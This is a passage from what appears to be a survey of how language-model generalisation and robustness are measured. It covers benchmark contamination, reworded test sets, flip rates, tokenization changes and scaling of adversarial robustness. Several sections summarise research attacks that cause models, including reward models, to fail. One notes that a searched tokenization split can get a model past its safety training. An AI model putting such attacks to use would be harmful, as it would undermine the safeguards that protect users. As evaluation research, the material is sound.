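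The checkpoint with less pretraining did better on both tests. It also did better than several others that Wen and colleagues added for comparison, including the final checkpoints from pretraining and from the phase that followed. The later checkpoints improved on tests similar to their further training, but not on the science questions or the attacks. A developer who took the last checkpoint would therefore have missed the one that transferred best.

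The 6.5-point difference on GPQA is not large for a test of its length. On the main version, which has 448 questions, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points if the two scores are independent, and a shorter version would make it less certain. The difference on prefilling attacks is much larger. But Wen and colleagues picked the two checkpoints because they were extreme, and comparing two checkpoints can't show how well the tests would rank the rest. For a stronger experiment, researchers would need to choose many checkpoints without looking at their scores on the conflict items, give them all the same further training, and measure the correlation between those scores and the later results.

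### How much hand-built items can show

A checkpoint that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. Wen and colleagues measured how closely scores on different datasets moved together across checkpoints. The correlation was only 0.43 even between two sets of film reviews with swapped labels, and it was near zero between sentiment and topic classification. A checkpoint can therefore follow a shortcut on one dataset and do the task on a similar one, so it would be misleading to say that the whole model does or doesn't generalise at that point.

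The design of the tests may contribute to this. Flipped Answer requires the model to follow an unusual pattern in the prompt and disregard what it learned in training, while Repetitive Answer requires it to disregard the prompt's pattern and use what it learned. If the model came to rely more on the prompt in general, its Flipped Answer score could rise and its Repetitive Answer score could fall. This would be a real change in the model's behaviour, but neither score alone would show whether the model had become better at generalising.

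The correct answer is also partly a matter of interpretation. After 32 sums with answers in counting order, both arithmetic and counting fit the prompt, which includes no instruction about which to use. Most people would do the sum, but a model trained to continue text could give 33 a high probability even if it can subtract. The Intuitive Answer test avoids this problem because its questions have a single correct answer and no preceding pattern. However, it has only three question templates, with 200 variants of each. Multi-hop Persona has only five questions for each historical figure, so each additional wrong answer lowers the score for that figure by 20 points.

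Even so, the swings occur in two families of models and on several kinds of test. They show that a model's behaviour can be unstable when a shortcut is available, even if its loss and benchmark scores are stable. Six sets of hand-built items and a few checkpoints are not enough evidence for the wider claim that general ability repeatedly breaks down and recovers during pretraining.

Larger models do better on these tests. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave the correct answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter one on the same prompts. On a letter-counting version of Repetitive Answer, the smaller model stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. Correlations between datasets were also higher in larger models, so doing well on one was a better sign of doing well on another. The larger models still had swings, but on harder items.

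Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict the view that scaling improves generalisation, but the advantage of larger models disappeared when they compared models at equal training compute instead of equal numbers of tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters uses more than four times as much compute per token as one with 7 billion, so at equal compute the smaller model has been trained on over four times as much text. On these tests, larger models may do better only because they were trained with more compute.

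### Delayed generalisation in grammar

Some networks learn their training examples first and begin to succeed on new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. Researchers usually demonstrate it by training a small network repeatedly on the same sums. Pretraining has no such fixed set of task examples, so Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, made a substitute by checking which phrases had appeared in the training text.

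One study trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The study classed each pair as seen or unseen by searching the training text for the exact words that carry the contrast, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference".

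On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models generally reached 80% accuracy on the seen pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unseen ones, in runs of 2,000 steps. The training loss fell smoothly and didn't show when the models began applying each pattern to new phrases. The log ratio of the two sentences' probabilities mostly improved over the same periods, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the result.

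*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2026) also reports delayed generalisation, in models that send each token through only some of their parts. The models generalise at different times for different groups of data. Muckatira and colleagues object that the models were fine-tuned before testing, which makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining.

Their own evidence comes from only five of the 67 grammatical datasets they started with. They excluded datasets that models learned too early or too late to show a delay, those that didn't suit the method, and one more that showed no delay. The delays were usually longer than those from random divisions of the same sizes, but random divisions don't control for how common the words are. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and models may learn to handle common words sooner.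 Some of the delay could therefore come from unfamiliar words and not from a late grasp of the grammatical rule.

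## New and reworded test questions

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions, which researchers call contamination. This happens because developers train on text from much of the public web, where benchmark questions circulate with their answers.

Contamination can lower held-out loss as well as raise accuracy. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on unfamiliar text and 0.1 on text it has memorised. If 1% of the held-out text also appears in the training data, the average loss falls to 1.98. That drop is almost five times the gap in pretraining loss between the AdamW and Nexus models. If larger models memorise more of their training data, contamination also makes a scaling curve steeper than it should be.

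### Why copies escape detection

Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words shared by a test item and a training document, and for GPT-4, shared strings of 50 characters. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that such checks miss paraphrased or translated test items. They used a language model as the judge instead and found that 8 to 18% of the programming test HumanEval overlapped with widely used training sets such as RedPajama. They also found overlap in text written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a developer who trains on synthetic data can contaminate a model without copying anything from the web.

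Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger search in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They took a 1% sample of OLMo 3's pretraining text and all of the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes. They turned each passage and each test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to check whether the closest passages were semantic duplicates, meaning that anyone who learned to solve the training item could also solve the test item.

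One study found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate is another function that does this. A typical programming course would include a similar exercise, and learning such exercises is part of learning to program. But this means that a high score on MBPP mainly shows that a model can do exercises it has practised.

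To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves and fine-tuned OLMo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but did not rise on TrueDetective, a related test of solving mysteries. They call this pattern shallow generalisation. TrueDetective is a weak control, though, because it may have been too hard to show any gain. OLMo 3 scored only 28% on it, and guessing gives 24%.

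In another experiment, duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the estimated rate in real training data. Scores on the unseen half of MuSR still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, a search of OLMo 3's data had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the result shows how much duplicates at that rate could raise scores but is not evidence that published MuSR scores are inflated. Removing every copied question is therefore not enough to make a benchmark unfamiliar to a model.

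### GSM1k, a newly written maths test

Writing new questions avoids the search. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write GSM1k, a counterpart to the GSM8K maths test, without help from language models. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. The team then audited the remaining problems and kept 1,205, chosen so that their answers matched GSM8K's in size.

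The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues checked this. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

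Some models scored up to 8 points worse on GSM1k. Scores dropped at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families, but hardly dropped for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. With tests of this length, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain an 8-point drop, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in one model means little unless other models in its family show it too.

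A drop didn't mean that a model had only memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times larger. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral took special care with the data for this model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

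Models with a lower loss per character on the GSM8K test questions tended to have a larger gap between their scores on the two tests (a rank correlation of 0.36). A low loss was therefore a weak sign here that a model's GSM8K score was inflated.

Memorised questions can't fully explain the gaps. One of the models with the largest gaps, a Mistral model trained with rewards for correct reasoning steps, assigned the test questions a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data resembling the benchmark, or choose the checkpoint that scores best on it. Spiesberger and colleagues later deliberately produced something close to the first of these.

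### GSM-Symbolic and its three kinds of change

Writing new problems by hand is slow, and they can differ from the old ones in ways nobody notices. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 existing GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them.

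GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions with extra conditions (a telephone call might get cheaper after 25 minutes, with a discount on large bills) and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

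| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
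| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Each model's score also varied between the 50 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data and not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

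### The statistical objections

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed much of this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They pointed out that some variation between versions of a test is inevitable. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is more than Gemma 2 9B's 3.0.

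Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new questions could contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the template allows only 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in addition, then estimated how accurate the models would be on this template with smaller numbers. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time instead of 82.1%. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points, although the same may not hold for the other 99 templates. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was under a point.

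Considered individually, only 3 of the 25 models scored significantly lower on the new questions, and one scored significantly higher. Two of these four results probably come from an error in the published scores. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same scores on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although the scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points. The other two results are for Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

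Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, and found significant drops for most models. Their test treats the original score as exact, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points if the questions are a sample of all such problems. In a later version of the paper, they accept that the drops are not significant under this assumption, and say that extensive testing would add little to their main point.

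The test that Ivanova and colleagues used has the opposite weakness. It makes a real drop harder to detect because it treats the old and new questions as unrelated, when each new question is a variant of an old one. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models and used a statistical model in which every template has its own difficulty. It found a significant change for 8 of the 20, before any correction for testing multiple models.

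They confirmed that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer predicted errors. Only Phi-3.5-mini still showed a significant change, and it barely passed the threshold. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only two models for which they could find no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

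With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points may not be statistically significant. When Ivanova and colleagues took one model from each of seven families and tested them together, they found some evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 with the largest models, 0.078 with the smallest). The models of 2024 therefore probably had a small drop, partly explained by arithmetic, but this is far from enough to conclude that they could not reason.

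### Irrelevant clauses in 2026

The drop from the irrelevant clauses was far too large for these objections to explain, and Ivanova and colleagues agreed that it was significant for every model. The remaining doubt is whether the clauses were clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable person might think each clause affected the answer.

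On all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, and accuracy on those questions fell by 0 to 2 points. One rejected clause, added to a question about the price of goods, gives last month's sale price of €12 each, so someone might reasonably wonder which price to use.

The test used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the 2024 paper appeared. Its drop also nearly vanished with the filtered clauses, so newer models alone can't explain the improvement. Some of the original clauses may also have been ambiguous, but not all of them were. For example, o1-preview had to add up a shopping bill, and the question included a note that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The model took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

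The GPT-5.5 filter may also have removed questions on which models make real mistakes, because a clause that misleads one language model is likely to look relevant to another. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero. But 117 questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of 3 or 4 points. Having people answer the questions would settle which clauses are ambiguous.

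On this evidence, the large failures reported in 2024 don't apply to Claude Opus 4.6 or similar models on school maths. We can learn little more about such models from GSM8K, because the best models had already passed 95% on it by mid-2024. Contamination is now a bigger concern for harder benchmarks, where new questions of matching difficulty take more work to write.

### Measures of consistency

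The studies so far mostly compare average accuracy on old and new items. This gap resembles effective robustness, with equal accuracy as the baseline instead of a fitted line. It can miss a model whose answers depend on the wording. In this invented example, two models answer five questions, each in four wordings:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
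| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |

Both models score 80% with every one of the four wordings, so the gap between any old and new wording is zero. Two other measures separate them:

- The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model is right in one wording and wrong in another. Between any two wordings it is 0% for A and 40% for B.
- The worst score over variants is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. It is 80% for A and 20% for B. (Some researchers instead report the lowest average for any single wording, which is 80% for both.)

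A is more predictable, but B isn't necessarily less able. If B answered all four wordings of each question and took the majority answer, it would get every question right.

Flip rates need to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that is always wrong never flips between right and wrong. If a model is right with probability p, independently each time, its flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which is 32% at 80% accuracy and about 10% at 95%. A more accurate model therefore tends to flip less, even if it is no more consistent in other respects. If a model picks its words partly at random, some answers will also change when it gets the same question twice, and the only way to measure how many is to repeat the unchanged question.

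### FLUKE and the size of Llama 3.1

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, measured flip rates for 17 kinds of change, from spelling mistakes to Singaporean English. GPT-4o made the changes, and people checked that each question could still be answered and whether the right answer had changed. There were about 100 items for each kind of change and task. Their results for GSM8K include three sizes of Llama 3.1:

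| Change to the question | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Active to passive | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Words replaced by related ones | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The differences between the two larger models are mostly a few questions out of 100 and could be due to chance. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes, but this understates the larger models' results. The flip rates for word replacement and style changes both fell by more than half, and these changes are hardly more superficial than changes to spelling.

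Negation is the exception, and it is a different kind of test. Unlike a change of spelling, adding "not" to a maths problem often changes the correct answer, so the model has to solve a new problem. A high flip rate may mean that the model ignored the negation or that the new problem is harder.

Newer models did better on the maths problems in GSM8K, where GPT-5 had a flip rate of 7% for negation and 1.6% on average. But the advantage didn't carry over to every task. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as "use two bullet points", GPT-5's rate was 23% for negation and 8.8% on average, slightly above that of the older Claude 3.5. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, flipped about twice as often as Llama 3.1 405B when picking out names of people and places in a text. Robustness to rewording on maths problems is therefore weak evidence of robustness on other tasks.

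### The same text in different tokens

The same text can also be given to a model as different tokens. A tokenizer always splits a word in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "time" could be split into "t" and "ime", or into four letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models on randomly chosen splits of questions in 27 languages. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3 on MGSM (a multilingual version of GSM8K) and MLQA (questions about a passage).

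| Model | MGSM, usual tokens | Relative loss of accuracy | MLQA, usual tokens | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3% | 21.1% | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.3% | 16.2% | 65.3% | 10.8% |

The larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy on both tests. On MGSM this looks like a real gain in robustness, because accuracy with the usual tokens barely changed with model size. On MLQA, every model lost about 7 points, and the relative loss fell only because the larger models started from a higher score. Ghosh and Jyothi also ran two multiple-choice tests, where the 14-billion-parameter model lost slightly less than the 8-billion one. The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions on these tests, so its results are unusable.

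Accuracy loss depended more on model family than on size. Averaged over six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24% of its accuracy and Qwen3 8B lost 11%, despite having about the same number of parameters. Accuracy fell less in English than in languages that the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces, so a robustness test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. Random splits also show only the typical damage, and a split found by deliberate search can do much more, including getting a model past its safety training.

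## Robustness to inputs chosen to cause errors

The tests in the last section used much the same rewordings for every model. An adversarial test instead searches for a change that makes the specific model being tested fail. It therefore measures the worst case, whereas held-out loss is an average.

### Average and worst case

Let x be an input from ordinary text, y the right answer and ℓ(x, y) the model's loss on it. The average measure is

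R_avg = E[ℓ(x, y)]

where E is the average over inputs. For a worst-case measure, the tester first chooses a set A(x) of allowed changes, meaning versions of x that still have the same right answer. The measure is then

R_worst = E[max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(x′, y)]

This measure still averages over questions, but it counts only the most damaging version of each. The result depends on A(x), so a claim that a model is robust is incomplete without A(x).

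A low average loss limits the worst-case loss, but the limit is too high to be useful. Since loss is never negative, an input with probability p can have a loss of at most R_avg/p, where R_avg is the average loss. If the average is 2 nats and an input has a probability of one in a trillion, the limit for that input is 2 trillion nats. Halving the average lowers the limit to 1 trillion nats, which is still high enough for the model to be completely wrong on that input.

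Random testing doesn't help much either, because the set of allowed changes can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ways to add ten tokens to a question. If a model fails on one in a billion of them, a million random trials will probably find none of the roughly 10^38 failures.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that the worst-case error of a one-layer transformer with simplified attention remains unlimited throughout training, even as its average error falls to its minimum. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow an unknown linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, so a large enough change to one of them can move the prediction to any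 value.

The theorem allows the altered value to be any size, and the worst case would be finite if that size were limited. But Anwar and colleagues found that standard eight-layer transformers were vulnerable to changes in a single example. Models that did about equally well on ordinary prompts could also have different weaknesses. Changes that caused an error in one large model often didn't cause the same error in another that differed only in its random seed.

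### Model size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They fine-tuned the models on up to six classification tasks, with 20,000 examples for each, then attacked them with three automated procedures. The table gives the lowest pre-attack accuracy across training runs.

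| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
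| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests.

The attack success rate counts only items that the model got right before the attack. Otherwise, a weak model's ordinary mistakes would look like a lack of robustness. This restriction works well for Spam but less well for Helpful. If a model with 60.9% accuracy knows some answers and guesses the rest, nearly two-thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses, which an attack may easily overturn.

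On IMDB, the attacks' median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On Spam, it was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. The Pythia models all learned from the same text, and larger ones predict such text better, so on Spam lower loss went with less robustness.

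In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and size had no clear effect on Helpful. Robustness rose steadily with size on StrongREJECT. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the models tested on it had received and the classifiers had not.

The researchers gave the main attack five times as many search steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch as on the other three classification tasks, to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. Trends within each task are therefore more informative than comparisons between tasks.

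### Adversarial training

Developers can make a model more robust by attacking it, adding the attacked examples to its training data with the right labels, and training it further. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked examples to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

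Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. The compute needed to train on one example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would have to need only one hundredth as many examples to use the same total compute. The actual reduction in examples was smaller. Larger models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but their advantage did not grow.

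Model size also affected how well training against one attack protected against others. When the attack changed text just before the end instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted changes at the beginning. Training against a weak attack gave small models more protection from a stronger one than it gave large models.

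At a fixed model size, attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. The attackers' advantage on Spam shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. It also assumes continued adversarial training, so we should not expect the same benefit from lower pretraining loss alone.

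### The case that capacity brings robustness

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness grows with capacity when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Their worst-case measure is

R_ρ = the highest value of L_Q over all task distributions Q within distance ρ of Q₀

Here Q₀ is the ordinary distribution of tasks and L_Q is the average loss on tasks from Q. The adversary can change which tasks are common, but cannot pick the single worst prompt. For a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, they prove that

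R_ρ ≤ L₀ + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

L₀ is the loss without any shift, d is the number of input features, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. Capacity is m, the size of the vectors used by each attention head (a part that selects relevant earlier tokens). A larger m reduces the first penalty, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift a model can safely tolerate grows at least as fast as √m.

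The second penalty doesn't contain m, so with a fixed number of examples, the shift that the formula guarantees to be safe levels off as m grows. The formula is also an upper limit, which can fall even if the true worst case doesn't change.

This result is compatible with Anwar and colleagues' theorem about a very similar model. In *Bigger Is Safer*, the task changes by a limited amount and the examples in the prompt still match the changed task, whereas Anwar and colleagues let the adversary put a false example in the prompt.

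Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 public models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the "safe radius", the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, the safe radius of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion one (0.60 against 0.57), which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller model having more layers.

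The safe radius depends on ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. Suppose two models each lose half a point of accuracy for every 1% of labels flipped. The one that starts at 95% accuracy has a safe radius of 50%, while the one that starts at 72% has a radius of 4%, although flipped labels harm both equally. In the experiment, the correlation between the safe radius and accuracy with correct labels was 0.90. Howe and colleagues' success rate removes much of this effect by leaving out items the model got wrong from the start.

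A large safe radius may also mean that a model ignores the examples. When half the labels are flipped in a task with two labels, the examples no longer show which label is right, so a model that still scores above 70% must be using what it already knows. Zhang and colleagues recognise this "pseudo-robustness" in their sentiment task. Wen and colleagues swapped the labels on film reviews and counted following the swapped labels as correct, whereas here it counts as a failure.

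Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, reach the opposite conclusion with a similar simplified transformer. They measure capacity by the rank r of a matrix in the attention layer, roughly the number of separate features the model can use. If a model of rank r already uses every feature that matters, a larger one of rank r′ has an extra error of about

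((r′ − r)/M) × (S + σ²)

where M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the strength of the useful signal and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. The larger model responds to features that contain only noise. If some useful features are still missing, the larger model also gains from covering them, so the total effect of size can go either way.

Shi and colleagues flipped labels in prompts for Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, on five language tasks. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels, but their accuracy fell more as the share of flipped labels rose. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat. Shi and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues measured the point where accuracy crosses 70%. A model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more of it and still do better on Zhang and colleagues' measure.

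### Reward models of three sizes

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models by reinforcement learning. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which as far as they know had no adversarial training. For the first three kinds of change below, an attack succeeds if a bad answer scores higher than the good one. The last kind adds an irrelevant sentence to a good answer, and the attack succeeds if the score rises at all.

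| Size | Letter and word edits | Token replacements | Plausible word replacements | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to edits and replacements, while failures from irrelevant sentences increased with model size. The first three columns use the same 100 prompts for every model, with three bad answers each. Differences of about 2 points between the smallest and largest models could easily be due to chance, but the 3-billion model's lead on edits and replacements is much too large to be.

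Three models are too few to establish a trend, and these started from different versions of Llama (3.2 for the two smaller ones, 3.1 for the largest). They still show that a bigger, more accurate reward model isn't necessarily harder to fool. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar case in the Llama 3.2 family. Models of different sizes had nearly equal accuracy on a set of MMLU questions, but in several runs the 11-billion-parameter model lost much more accuracy under attack than smaller ones did. That model also handles images, so size is again not the only difference.

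### How the allowed changes affect the trend

Increasing model size helps more consistently when the input changes aren't chosen to defeat a particular model, as with the random tokenizations tested by Ghosh and Jyothi. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a failure rate that drops by 13 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Despite the paper's title, that average mostly covers changes such as random noise, geometric masks and standard image corruptions, so it is closer to a test of typical damage than of the worst case.

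Larger models can be more robust than smaller ones even to deliberately misleading prompts, if the test restricts what the prompts contain. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put true but distracting statements before a question. GPT-2 models normally complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". After enough repetitions of a sentence stating that Nadal is not good at basketball, they answer "basketball". The 12-layer model switched after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer model after 8 and the 36-layer model after 11.

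Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer in which each layer makes one small correction to the prediction. A deeper model can make more, finer corrections, so the distracting statements cause smaller errors. Anwar and colleagues, who allowed false examples, found no consistent benefit from extra layers. The results may differ because the two studies allowed different changes to the input, although they also used different tasks and models.

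### How long the test searches

No practical test can try every allowed change, so the worst failure it finds is only a lower limit on the true worst case. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack. They describe the relationship as

log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

where s is the success rate, C is the attack compute, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, and a success rate of 1% becomes 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Larger models usually had a smaller a, but not for every task and attack.

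Tamber and colleagues show that a short search for attacks can overstate a model's robustness. They tested two versions of a retriever (a model that finds relevant passages), an ordinary one and one trained to resist simple edits. With a small search budget, attacks succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary version and 9% against the resistant one. With a larger budget, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%.

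Comparisons between model sizes also depend on whether search effort is measured in steps or compute. Larger Pythia models generally took more search steps to defeat than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step uses more compute on a larger model, so a large Qwen2.5 model can look no more robust than a small one when both face the same number of steps, but more robust when both face the same compute.

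## Measures taken from weights, activations and theory

All the tests so far depend on someone's choice of text, tasks, prompts or attacks, and a model can fail on cases nobody chose. A number calculated from the model or its training run would avoid that choice. The main candidates are the flatness of the loss, the geometry of the weights and activations, mathematical bounds on the loss, and epiplexity, which measures how much learnable structure the training data contain.

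### Predicting the gap and choosing a model

Many of these measures aim to predict the generalisation gap, which is a model's loss on new data minus its training loss. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, point out that even a good prediction of the gap may not identify the best model, because the loss on new data also depends on the training loss. In this invented example, a measure that predicted the gap perfectly would favour Model A, although Model B does better on new data:

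| | Training loss | Gap | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

To be worth using, a measure also has to choose better than validation loss, which developers already have.

### Flatness in biology and chemistry

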